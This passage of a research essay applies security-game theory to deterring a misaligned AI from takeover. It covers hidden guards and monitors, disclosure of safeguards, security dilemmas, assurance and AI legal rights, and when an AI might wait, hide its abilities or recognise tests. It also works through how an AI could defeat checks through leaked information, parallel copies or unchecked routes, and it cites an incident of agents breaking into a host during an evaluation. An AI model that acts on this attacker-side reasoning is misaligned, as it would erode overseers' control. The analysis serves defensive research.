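Announcing any probability between 60% and 80% that the guard is at A deters the attacker, because both sites are worth less than 40 to it. But if humans also reveal where the guard is today, the attacker goes to the other site and gets 50 or 100, which averages 66.7 if the guard is at A two-thirds of the time. If humans announce nothing, the attacker has to guess the probability, and an attacker that guesses 50% will attack A.

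Game theorists call this a security game, and they call the defender's announced policy a commitment. The defender chooses the odds first, and the attacker learns them before choosing a target. The commitment has to be binding, because humans may later be tempted to abandon it. If the guard found travelling between the sites tedious and stayed at A, an attacker that discovered this would attack B.

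Humans could show that they were keeping to the odds without revealing the guard's position in advance. They could draw up each week's schedule at random and publish a code computed from it that nobody could use to work out the schedule. At the end of the week they would publish the schedule, and anyone could check that it matched the code. Over a year, an AI could see that the schedules put the guard at A about two-thirds of the time. It would still need evidence that the guard had followed them.

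Humans may not know whether an AI has learned their policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds that in many realistic games the best policy to announce is also a sound one against an attacker that cannot observe it, so this uncertainty often matters less when deciding where to place guards. The result does not mean that an AI will be deterred by odds it does not know.

The policy is sensitive to small leaks. Suppose humans choose odds of two-thirds, and the AI gets a report on the guard's position that is right 60% of the time wherever the guard is. If the report puts the guard at B, the AI should believe that this is true with probability

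(1/3 × 0.6)/(1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.43.

Attacking A is now worth about 43, so the AI attacks. Any report that is right more than about 57% of the time can lead it to attack. An AI might easily get information that accurate by seeing the guard's travel bookings or finding a pattern in supposedly random schedules.

An AI with several copies could also attack both sites at once. The guard would stop one copy and the other would succeed, giving the AI an average payoff of 66.7, the same as if it knew where the guard was. The odds deter such an AI only if catching one copy lets humans stop the rest in time.

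### Hiding how many guards there are

In the guard example, the attacker knows there is only one guard. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender that can hide some of its guards, as police do when they send out officers in plain clothes. The defender cannot pretend to have more guards than it has.

In one example, a police station protects three districts. An attacker who meets no patrol gains 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. If the attacker meets a patrol, neither side gains or loses anything. The station is equally likely to have one patrol or two.

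If the police have two patrols and say so, their best plan is to cover districts A and B seven-eighths of the time each and district C a quarter of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 1.5 wherever he goes, and the police lose 1.5 on average. If they show only one patrol, the attacker cannot tell whether there is a second, and he knows that a single patrol would have to divide its time between A and B. He expects to gain 3 by attacking either, which is better than going to C, so he attacks one of them. The police have put a patrol in each, so they lose nothing.

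This advantage of secrecy depends on what the two sides want. Guo and colleagues change the example so that the police gain 8 by catching the attacker in C. The police can then steer him to C by openly committing to the original odds, because these leave him indifferent between the districts and the model makes the usual assumption that he breaks ties in their favour. They gain 0.5 on average, compared with 0 if they hide a patrol.

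Guo and colleagues prove that hiding guards is at least as good as open commitment when one side's gain is always the other's loss. They also compared the two policies in random games with 20 targets and up to eight guards. The games varied in how opposed the two sides' interests were, from 0.8 to 1 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly opposed. Secrecy did better on average only above about 0.93. The researchers suggest that many real security problems lie near this boundary, which would explain why police use both uniforms and plain clothes.

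Humans and an AI may value the same targets differently. An AI might value a data centre for its computing power, while humans care most about the hospital that depends on it. Humans could then commit to heavily protecting whatever they most need to keep, and steer the AI towards something they could replace.

The attacker in this model must attack somewhere. If he could instead stay at home for a payoff of 2.5, police with two patrols could deter him by showing both, because attacking any district would then earn him at most 1.5. The police would lose nothing, just as they lose nothing when they hide a patrol and catch him. But humans whose defences might fail in practice would rather deter an attack than rely on stopping it.

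### When to concentrate the checks

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that whether it helps to announce exactly what one will check depends on how strong the incentive is when people do not know. He studies school tests by analogy with police deterring speeding drivers. For pupils who find learning hard, he recommends announcing exactly what the test will cover, since they might otherwise not study at all. A less specific announcement works better for pupils who learn easily, because it leads them to study more widely.

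Suppose a road is 100 miles long, each police officer can watch one mile, speeding over a mile is worth $10 to a driver, and the fine is $100. Drivers will not speed on a mile where they think the chance of meeting an officer is above 10%.

| What the police reveal | 20 officers | 5 officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the number of officers | No speeding on any of the 100 miles | No effect |
| Each officer's position | No speeding on 20 miles | No speeding on 5 miles |

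Police with 20 officers can protect the whole road by hiding their positions. If they have only five, drivers ignore them because the chance of meeting one on any mile is 5%, so the police do better to reveal where they are.

The police with five officers can do even better by announcing that all five will patrol somewhere within a particular 40-mile stretch. The chance of meeting one there is 12.5% per mile, so nobody speeds on those 40 miles. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *Optimal Crackdowns*, study publicised crackdowns of this kind, in which the police choose some people or places for extra attention and announce this beforehand. The drivers in this example slow down even though they know the true odds, so the police don't need to bluff people into overestimating the risk, which is how some criminologists explain crackdowns.

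Humans with too few reviewers to check everything their AI systems do could use the same approach. They might announce that they will check one in five requests to change a security setting, instead of spreading the same number of checks across all actions and reviewing one in a thousand. This would leave other actions unchecked. That may be acceptable for an AI that takes many small shortcuts, but an AI that needs only one route to take control would use one that isn't checked.

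### Holding some defences back

Humans can also disclose how much they have spent on protection while hiding what they have protected. Dighe, Zhuang and Bier argue in *Secrecy in Defensive Allocations as a Strategy for Achieving More Cost-Effective Attacker Deterrence* (2009) that this can deter an attacker at lower cost.

Suppose an AI could attack any one of ten data centres, each worth 60 to it, and would get nothing from one that humans had protected. Cooperation is again worth 40. If the AI knows that humans have protected four of the ten, but not which, an attack is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36, and it cooperates. If it knows which four, it attacks one of the other six and gets 60. Humans who reveal the locations would have to protect all ten. If they also hide the total, the AI may guess too low. An AI that expects only two protected centres values an attack at 48 and makes it. (Hiding the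 total is a form of ambiguity about overall strength, with the uncertain effects that this has on an AI's choice.)

An attacker may learn more about a defence over time. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) model a defender and an attacker who meet over several periods, and find that secrecy and deception can still make defence more cost-effective, sometimes for more than one period. For humans, the value of secrecy would depend on whether an AI could learn from one attempt and still be able to make another.

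Humans with several quite different defences can decide which to reveal by applying Green and Long's tests of how replaceable each one is and how easy it is to counter. In the early 1980s the United States revealed one electronic capability and hid another. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. This revealed that the United States could intercept low-level voice messages, but that ability was useful rather than unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to be slow to change their equipment. According to East German intelligence, the United States was also developing CANOPY WING, a way to disrupt Soviet military command. It apparently kept this secret because the weaknesses CANOPY WING exploited would have been fairly cheap for the Soviets to fix.

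A hidden defence can still protect humans if the visible ones fail to deter an AI. Suppose an AI knows of a robust defence that would limit its chance of success to 0.35, but doesn't know about a monitor that would stop 60% of the attempts that got past that defence. Its true chance of success is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. If the AI makes an attempt only when it thinks its chance of success is at least 0.4, the visible defence alone deters it. If its threshold is 0.3, it makes an attempt, but is much less likely to succeed than it thinks.

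Humans could also tell the AI that they have a further defence without describing it. If the AI gives this claim a 50% chance of being true, it estimates its chance of success at (0.35 + 0.14)/2, or about 0.25, and even the AI with the lower threshold holds back. The AI might believe the claim because humans have already shown that they can build one defence that works. They would lose this credibility if the AI caught them claiming to have a defence that did not exist.

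### Evidence from car thieves and hackers

LoJack is a small radio transmitter, hidden in a car, that police can track if the car is stolen. Thieves know that some cars have one, but they can't tell which from the outside. LoJack became available in different American cities at different times, so Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, compared how car theft changed in cities with and without it.

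Car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, while other kinds of crime changed little. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, an additional device benefited society by about 15 times its cost. The car's owner received less than a tenth of this benefit. Most of it went to other people, because thieves could not tell which cars had the device and so also stole fewer of the cars without it.

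The study supports announcing that checks exist and hiding where they are. It also suggests that AI companies might spend too little on hidden defences. If one company's secret monitors made an AI cautious about every data centre, that company's competitors would be safer without paying anything. But deterrence may not explain all of the fall in car theft, since some thieves may have stopped only because police followed the signals and arrested them.

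In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested disclosure more directly. More than 130 professional "red teamers", whom organisations pay to attack their own computer systems, tried to break into a test network. Some of the networks contained decoys, which look like real computers but exist only to mislead intruders. The researchers also told some of the attackers that the network might be deceiving them, and said nothing to the others. This produced four groups:

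| | Attackers knew that deception was possible | Attackers heard nothing about deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoys present | Told, with decoys | Not told, with decoys |
| No decoys | Told, without decoys | Not told, without decoys |

Attackers who faced decoys and had been told about them changed their behaviour the most, compared with attackers who faced no deception of any kind. Disclosure seems to have made the decoys more effective, probably because the attackers knew that some machines were decoys but not which ones, and so had reason to doubt all of them.

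These attackers had agreed to attack, so the experiment could measure how deception affected their progress but not whether it would have deterred them. The car thieves, by contrast, could decide not to steal, but nobody controlled what they knew about LoJack.

Neither group is much like an AI. Human intruders get tired, lose confidence and have limited time to examine suspicious machines. An AI might examine every machine on the network for small differences and share what it finds with its other copies. A car thief usually risks arrest for a few thousand dollars and can try another car next week, while an AI that tries to take control may have far more to gain and only one chance. The more general lesson, that uncertainty about where a defence is can protect undefended places, depends less on these human traits and should apply to any attacker that weighs the odds and cannot find the defence.

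### When to reveal a hidden defence

Humans who keep a defence secret can still reveal it later. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines when a state should reveal a secret weapon to a rival in a crisis. If the state reveals it too early, the rival can copy it or find a countermeasure, but if the state waits too long, it may lose the chance to influence the rival's decision.

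Their formal model has two states, one of which is challenging the other, and it identifies several situations in which revealing makes sense:

- One state is much stronger, but its rival does not realise this. Revealing the weapon can replace a more dangerous show of force.
- The two are about equally strong, and the rival is gambling, perhaps because its leaders think they are losing anyway. The weapon may persuade them that the gamble is worse than they thought.
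- A state's equipment has performed badly in some other conflict, and its rivals have lowered their opinion of it. Showing something new can make up for this.

Humans have most to gain from proving their defences to an AI when those defences are strong but the AI doesn't realise it. An AI willing to gamble on poor odds is harder to influence. If it expects its developer to delete it next week, it may act even with almost no chance of success, and humans might do more by changing what it expects from cooperation.

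If an AI escaped from one company's data centre, AIs elsewhere might conclude that defences were weak everywhere. A company with a better monitor might then have a reason to publish the monitor's results, even if it had previously preferred to keep them private.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate the model largely with imagined crises, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, so there is little evidence of how well it predicts what states do. They also assume that leaders have time to reconsider. Their advice that governments prepare options in advance matters even more with an AI that might act within minutes. Humans would need to decide beforehand which defences to reveal, and prepare evidence that an AI could check quickly.

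Mahnken adds that a state should consider how fast its rival could counter the capability and how fast it could take the next step itself. Suppose an AI would need six months to find a way around a monitor once humans had shown that it worked. If humans could replace the monitor in four months, they could reveal each monitor in turn and always have a working defence. If they needed a year, the AI would have the advantage for six months, so they would do better to keep the monitor secret until its replacement was half finished.

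Using a defence can reveal it as surely as announcing it. In 1986 the US Air Force nearly sent the F-117 to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal that the aircraft existed. Humans would face a similar decision if a hidden monitor detected a small violation by an AI. Stopping the AI might show it, or its other copies, how humans had found out. Ignoring the violation would keep the monitor secret but let the AI continue, and it might conclude that nobody was watching.

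### What AI developers publish and what they redact

AI companies already disclose their defences only in part, although mostly with human attackers in mind. When the leading developers release a new model, they usually publish a "system card" that describes how they tested it and what safeguards it has. They tend to report overall results and the general type of safeguard, but usually withhold the exact test questions on dangerous subjects, the settings at which a filter acts, and most details of how they protect the model's weights.

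For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that check what users ask a model and what it answers. In an automated test, attempts to get forbidden information succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The paper explains how the company trained the filters, but readers cannot download them to practise against. Anthropic then invited the public to try to defeat a version of the system. Four people got past every level, which showed the company where the system was weak and showed everyone else that it was hard to defeat.

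Companies also tell some outsiders more about their safeguards than they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they let government testers in the United States and Britain examine their safeguards, and fixed weaknesses the testers found. This gives the companies some of the benefit of outside criticism without revealing what the testers saw to every possible attacker.

California has written a similar compromise into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also publish a report when they release a new model of this kind.

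SB 53 lets developers redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not mention hiding information from an AI. A developer could probably argue that public safety or cybersecurity justified removing the details of a monitor, but would normally have to say that it had removed something. An AI that read the document might learn that an undisclosed safeguard existed, though not how it worked.

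The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives an AI a reason to believe a published claim that a safeguard works, even when the developer has redacted the explanation. The reason is fairly weak, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and outsiders who see only the redacted version may never discover that the claim was false.

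## When visible strength provokes an AI or makes it wait

Convincing an AI that human defences are strong could backfire, even if humans reveal nothing about how those defences work. The AI may attack first if it learns how easily humans could destroy it. Or, if it expects to lose a conflict now, it may cooperate only until it is strong enough to win.

### Stenseke's argument from suspicion

Besides worrying that a misaligned AI could use published control research, Stenseke worries about what it would conclude from that research about people. His argument from suspicion has three steps:

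1. If people do not keep their work on controlling AGI secret, an AGI will learn of it.
2. This will make humanity look threatening to the AGI.
3. An AGI that sees humanity as a threat is more likely to act against it.

In his 2025 talk, Stenseke took the argument as far as the AGI seeing humanity as a threat, but only the third step makes that dangerous. The argument applies to robust defences as well as fragile ones. Even a limit on outgoing data shows an AI that humans want to confine it.

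The second step depends on what the AI would have believed anyway. It could easily work out that humans own the computers it runs on and that companies retire old models, so a paper about shutting AI down might add little to its fears. Hidden plans might even alarm the AI more than published ones if it discovered them.

The third step is also uncertain, because an AI that feared humans might hide, bargain or obey instead of attacking. Its choice depends partly on how much it expects to gain by cooperating. In Saklakov's model, an AI values permanent control at 99r, where r is its reward per time step, and it values cooperation less the more likely humans are to shut it down. The table gives the attempt threshold for different risks of shutdown, assuming that trying does not itself reduce the AI's reward and that failure leaves it with nothing.

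| Chance of shutdown per step while the AI cooperates | Value of cooperation | Attempt threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 91r | 0.92 |
| 1% | 50r | 0.51 |
| 5% | 17r | 0.17 |
| 10% | 9r | 0.09 |

An AI with a 20% chance of success cooperates if it sees a 1% risk that humans will shut it down even though it has done nothing wrong, and attacks if it sees a 5% risk. A public test of a shutdown system could therefore provoke this AI, but only if the test raised its estimate of that risk.

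*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the related worry that writing about these dangers could give future AIs bad ideas. It argues that someone on the internet will always call AI unsafe, so developers should not build an AI that such talk would make dangerous. The same argument counts against relying on silence to keep an AI from becoming suspicious. But the argument doesn't help people who expect a company to build such an AI anyway.

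### The security dilemma

The problem behind Stenseke's argument is what political scientists call a security dilemma. The steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe, and the other side's response makes the first less safe in turn. This can lead to war even if neither side wants one.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the idea to humans and AI. They think humans could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent. As that point approached, humans would fear that the AI was about to become too powerful to stop, and the AI would expect them to try to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

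Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma eases when states can tell defence from attack. A state that builds forts along its border becomes safer without threatening anyone, since it cannot use them to invade. Its neighbours can also infer something about its intentions from its choice of forts over tanks. The dilemma is worst when the same weapons serve for both attack and defence and attacking is easier than defending.

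To apply this test to defences against AI, we can ask what each could do to an AI that cooperates.

| Human measure | What it could do to an AI that cooperates |
| --- | --- |
| Manual controls on a power grid | Nothing |
| Stockpiles of vaccines | Nothing |
| A limit on outgoing data | Keep it from moving to other computers |
| A monitor that reports to an engineer | Give humans a reason to retrain or replace it |
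| A switch that cuts a data centre's power | Stop it until humans restore the power |
| A way to find and delete every copy | Destroy it |

The hardened power grid and the vaccines pass easily, while the ability to delete every copy clearly fails. The switch and the monitor are harder to classify because humans could use them to defend themselves or to get rid of an AI they no longer wanted.

Even a purely protective measure can worry an adversary that relies on being able to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could help a state build a perfect missile defence, which would neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. Manual controls on the power grid could worry an AI in a similar way. If society would collapse without the AI, humans will hesitate to switch it off, and they will hesitate less once they can run the grid themselves. But this should worry the AI only if it thinks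 humans want to switch it off.

Humans can therefore advertise hardened infrastructure with little risk of provocation, but they are unlikely to give up the ability to shut AI systems down.

### When humans and an AI each fear an attack

Saklakov models this situation as a game in which humans either trust an AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. The table uses invented numbers that follow his ranking of the outcomes. If the AI fights and succeeds, it gains 100 and humans lose 100. Its probability of success is 0.2 if humans trust it and 0.1 if they pre-empt it. Humans gain 10 if they trust the AI and it cooperates.

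| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans trust | Humans 10, AI 40 | Humans −20, AI 20 |
| Humans pre-empt | Humans 0, AI 0 | Humans −10, AI 10 |

Peace is stable here, because the AI does better to cooperate if it expects humans to trust it, and humans do better to trust the AI if they expect it to cooperate. War is also stable, because each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. The AI fights if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that humans will pre-empt it. Humans pre-empt if they think the AI is more likely to fight than to cooperate.

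Stronger defences make both sides less inclined to attack. If they halve the AI's chances to 0.1 and 0.05, it fights only if it thinks pre-emption is more than six-sevenths likely, and humans pre-empt only if they think the AI is more than two-thirds likely to fight. So showing strength promotes peace in this game unless it also makes the AI expect pre-emption much more.

Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if the AI would do at least as well by fighting humans who trust it as by cooperating with them. He calls pre-emption the humans' "dominant strategy" in this case, but a dominant strategy is best whatever the AI does, and on his own ranking humans do better to trust an AI that cooperates. His conclusion still holds if the AI does strictly better by fighting, because humans can then predict that it will fight. If the AI does equally well either way, peace remains possible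 but fragile.

Saklakov's basic model also assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds. An AI there may prefer peace because it cares little about the future, faces little risk of shutdown, would find the losses from fighting too great or has values that rule it out, but never because its attempt might fail. In the table, even a completely selfish AI prefers peace with trusting humans, because a takeover attempt would probably fail. Saklakov acknowledges that strong enough controls could have this effect, so his result doesn't show that aligning the AI is the only way to keep the peace.

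He also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. Suppose instead that humans think 60% of AIs like this one would fight no matter what humans did, but cannot tell which ones. Humans will then act first against all these AIs, and the other 40%, expecting this, will fight too. With the stronger defences, humans would risk trusting the AIs, and the 40% would cooperate. Saklakov warns that checking an AI's incentives exactly could be impossible in practice, because the calculations may become too large for any computer.

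### Joining threats to assurance

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that threatening to shoot someone if they take another step works only if they expect to be safe standing still. Likewise, an AI that expects humans to delete it no matter what it does has no reason to hold back.

A threat without assurance can even backfire. In the running example, a threat that makes failure worth −100 raises the attempt threshold from 0.4 to 0.7. But if the AI believes there is a 50% chance that humans will punish it even if it cooperates, cooperation is worth only 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30. The threshold, (C − F)/(V − F), then falls to 70/200, or 0.35, below the 0.4 it would be with no threat. The threat lowers the threshold whenever the AI puts the chance of undeserved punishment above three-sevenths, or about 43%.

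Legal rights for AI systems could provide some assurance. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein argue, as Mohseni summarises their proposal, that rights to make contracts and own property would let humans and AIs trade repeatedly to the benefit of both. Saklakov describes their starting point as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other even though both would do better if both cooperated. Repeated trade changes this because a side that betrays the other gives up its future gains. For example, if an AI earns 1 unit a year from trade and values each year at 90% of the one before, its future trade is worth 9 units, so it will betray humans only if it gains more than 9 units by doing so.

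Legal protection against shutdown could matter more than property. On Saklakov's figures, cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise the attempt threshold from 0.51 to 0.92.

Mohseni objects that rights will restrain an AI only while it gains more from trading with humans than from betraying them, and that the gain from trade disappears as the AI stops needing what humans supply. If the yearly gain in the example fell to 0.1, the future trade would be worth only 0.9. Salib and Goldstein themselves exclude from their argument the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Property could also help a misaligned AI win, since the AI could spend its earnings on computers.

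An AI also has to believe the assurance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public commitments that would damage its reputation if it broke them. It could also offer "foreclosure guarantees", their term for actions that would make the feared attack difficult or impossible. An AI company could similarly promise an independent hearing before it deleted any model, or deposit each retired model with a trustee it could not overrule.

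Patell and Guest see two difficulties with such commitments. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a state that has grown far more powerful, and a state's intentions may change with its leaders. An AI might likewise doubt a promise from a company whose directors could change next year. But partial reassurance may be enough if the other side is unsure how great the threat is. In the trust game with the original defences, humans only need to convince the AI that the chance of pre-emption is below two-thirds.

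A guarantee that humans will never delete an AI would protect misaligned systems as well as aligned ones. Ideally, humans would give up the power to harm AIs that cooperate while keeping the power to stop those that attack. To do this reliably, humans would need to tell the two apart.

### Waiting until the odds improve

An AI that holds back because its chance of success is 0.2 may make an attempt when its chance reaches 0.5, since an attempt would then be worth 50 to it, more than the 40 it expects from cooperation. Its goals don't have to change for this to happen, and it may look perfectly cooperative until then.

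Goldstein expects AI systems to keep getting stronger because developers train them with more computing power and data, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help improve other AI systems. But deterrence depends on whether AI systems get stronger faster than human defences do. If humans strengthen their defences fast enough to keep the AI's chance at 0.35, it continues to cooperate.

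An AI may also have reasons not to wait. Its developer might replace it with a newer model or retrain it with different goals. Another AI might take control first, and Saklakov suggests that one misaligned AI could confront humans early to gain an advantage over another. If x is the probability that the AI loses its opportunity in one of these ways and gets nothing, waiting is worth 50(1 − x), ignoring anything it earns in the meantime. An immediate attempt with a 0.2 chance of success is worth 20, so the AI attacks now if x is above 60%. The prospect of growth makes it more patient, since it would attack at anything above 50% if it did not expect to get stronger.

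Humans who can see the AI growing stronger also have a reason to attack early. Goldstein describes a model with two rounds of bargaining, in which the winner of an early war also takes the resources available later. We can extend it to many rounds, each with resources worth 1, and assume that a war permanently destroys a fifth of them. If humans fight now, when the AI's chance of winning is 0.2, they expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in every round. If they keep the peace, they get at most 1 in this round. Once the AI's chance reaches 0.5, it will demand at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per round, leaving them at most 0.6. Compared with fighting now, peace therefore gives humans at most 0.36 more in this round and at least 0.04 less in each later round. If the AI would stay that strong for more than nine later rounds, humans do better to fight now, and an AI that expects this may strike first.

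The AI could prevent a war by promising to keep accepting today's terms, but it would have a reason to break that promise once it was stronger. Humans cannot solve this problem by showing or hiding their defences, because both sides already agree on each side's odds of winning. According to Goldstein, sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, which may give the two sides time to adjust their bargain. He recommends limiting how quickly AI capabilities improve. That would give the AI less to gain by waiting and humans less reason to attack early.

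Humans may not notice when the AI becomes strong enough. Mohseni considers humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and assumes that such AIs are not too common. A highly capable AI then does better to hide its abilities if the expense of hiding them is less than

(1 − η)V,

where V is what it gains by continuing and η (the Greek letter eta) is the probability that a test detects the concealment. If continuing is worth 40 and tests detect concealment 30% of the time, the AI will give up as much as 28 to hide its abilities. This applies to aligned AIs as well as misaligned ones, so catching an AI hiding its abilities does not prove that it has bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises humans not to decide whether to halt an AI on the basis of capability alone.

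### Hiding strength to draw out an early attempt

If showing strength only postpones an attempt, humans might do better to hide it, so that a misaligned AI tries while it is still likely to fail. In the running example, an AI that thinks strong defences are only 30% likely puts its chance of success at 0.48 and makes an attempt, but its real chance is 0.2. If it fails, humans learn that it is misaligned and can examine it and look for the same fault in other systems.

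But humans lose control one time in five. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what they could achieve by making the AI wait. Suppose they have a 30% chance each year of discovering that the AI is misaligned and safely stopping it.

| How long the AI waits before an attempt at 0.5 | Chance that humans have not stopped it | Chance of a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 70% | 35% |
| 2 years | 49% | 25% |
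| 3 years | 34% | 17% |

Provoking an attempt now is better than delaying it by one or two years, but worse than delaying it by three. In general, waiting is safer if humans have more than a 60% chance of finding and stopping the AI before it makes an attempt. They might also use the time to improve their defences, so that even an AI they hadn't found would have less than a 50% chance of succeeding. And if the AI would never have become strong enough to make an attempt, provoking it now would risk losing control needlessly.

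Humans could instead stage a fake opportunity in which the AI cannot succeed. This could expose a misaligned AI without the one-in-five risk, but a cautious AI might recognise the test. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when humans are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

Experts disagree on whether a misaligned AI would reveal itself by turning against humans too early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might behave well while weak and turn against humans only when it was strong enough to win, which he called a "treacherous turn". On this view, humans should not expect a warning from a failed attempt, and an AI's good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of what it will do later.

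The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. An AI might also act too early because it overestimates itself or plans badly. One that wanted something less ambitious than control of the world, such as access to a particular computer, might not need to wait.

Rendall and colleagues cite an incident from 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a testing organisation that investigated the incident, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. The incident shows that AI systems can do serious harm without waiting until they are strong enough to get away with it. It is weaker evidence of how an AI with long-term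 plans would behave, because such an AI would have much more to lose by revealing itself.

Humans should therefore prepare for early attempts without relying on them to reveal misaligned AIs. AIs that plan poorly or expect to lose their chance soon are the most likely to try early, so a series of failed attempts would not show that humans had found the more patient ones.

### How long deterrence can last

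Time gained by deterrence is valuable only if humans use it before deterrence stops working. Mohseni assumes that any fixed loss humans can impose will shrink relative to what AI can produce, which would make threats of punishment less effective. The table multiplies the value of success and cooperation by ten and then by a hundred, while the worst humans can do to an AI that fails stays the same.

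| Value of success | Value of cooperation | Value of failure | Attempt threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40 | −100 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 400 | −100 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | −100 | 0.41 |

The threshold falls back towards 0.4, where it would be if humans could not punish the AI at all. Deterrence by denial does not weaken in this way, because it works by keeping the AI's chance of success low. But a more capable AI will be better at overcoming defences, so humans have to keep improving them.

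Mohseni's own model concerns whether a peaceful agreement leaves humans at least as well off as they were before AI. Humans can get something from an AI that does not care about them only by supplying things it needs or by being able to hurt it. Let θ (theta) be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and γ (gamma) the fraction of its potential output that humans could make it lose. If humans need a share h of all resources to be as well off as before, the AI will leave them that much only if

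h < 1 − θ + γ.

When the AI no longer needs human help, θ is 1, and humans are safe by this standard only if γ is greater than h. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive for humans, so that they need only a tenth of them and h is 0.1. If the AI could produce 250 units of output and humans can make it lose 50, γ is 0.2, which is enough. If it could produce 5,000 and humans can still make it lose only 50, γ is 0.01, and the AI has no reason to leave them a tenth of the resources.

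Mohseni makes clear that the shrinking of γ is an assumption. Humans might learn to impose larger losses as AI becomes more productive, perhaps with help from AI systems that remain on their side. Humans might also need a smaller share as technology improves, although Mohseni doubts that their need for land, food and energy can shrink indefinitely.

Humans could also stop misaligned versions of an AI from spreading by penalising them early. In Mohseni's model, versions that keep more resources grow faster, so a misaligned version that leaves nothing to humans has an advantage over one that leaves them 20%. If monitors catch the misaligned version 80% of the time and take away half its resources, it loses 40% on average, more than the other version gives up, and dies out. This can work even if the AI never thinks about the penalty. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they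 become less reliable as misaligned versions spread among them. With these numbers, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than half the population.

Mohseni discusses Matthew Barnett's argument that once an AI no longer needs humans, it also has less reason to harm them. If its goals required only limited resources, it might leave humans alone even after they had lost the power to resist. Mohseni accepts this for humans who care only about what they consume, but thinks some alignment is still necessary if they also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI whose goals could use any amount of energy and materials would also want what humans have.

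Mohseni therefore recommends preserving the ability to penalize AI, and using the time this gives to find ways to check alignment and hold AI systems to their promises. Humans should negotiate those promises while they can still halt the development of more capable and independent AI, because the AI would have more bargaining power later.

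## Human resolve and how it could be shown

Humans may be able to stop an AI and still fail to do so, because the measures most likely to work would also hurt people. In the running example, suppose a shutdown of every data centre in a region would cut the AI's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2. If the AI thinks humans are only 40% likely to order it, it expects to succeed with probability

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44.

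This is above the AI's threshold of 0.4, so it makes an attempt. It would hold back if it thought the order was at least 50% likely.

Better technology can only partly make up for weak resolve. A shutdown certain to defeat the AI would deter it if the AI thought the order 40% likely, because its chance of success would then be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But if it thought the order only 30% likely, its chance would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the shutdown would not deter it.

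The order also has to come in time. Suppose officials are 80% likely to give it and, if they do, 60% likely to act before the AI has copied itself elsewhere. The shutdown then works in 48% of cases, and the AI, which expects about a 41% chance of success, makes an attempt.

### When humans would accept the damage

Whether humans would order the shutdown depends partly on how much damage it would do and how sure they are that they need it. Suppose losing control would cost them 100 and the shutdown would cost them K. If an attempt is really under way, the shutdown cuts the chance of losing control by 0.4, which is worth 40. If humans put the probability of a real attempt at π, the shutdown is worthwhile when

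40π > K.

If K is 20, humans have to think a real attempt is more likely than not. If manual controls and spare systems reduced K to 8, they would need to be only 20% sure. Officials may also hesitate because a leader who orders a shutdown will get the blame for the damage, and nobody can prove what would have happened without the shutdown.

### Three extreme responses to a rogue AI

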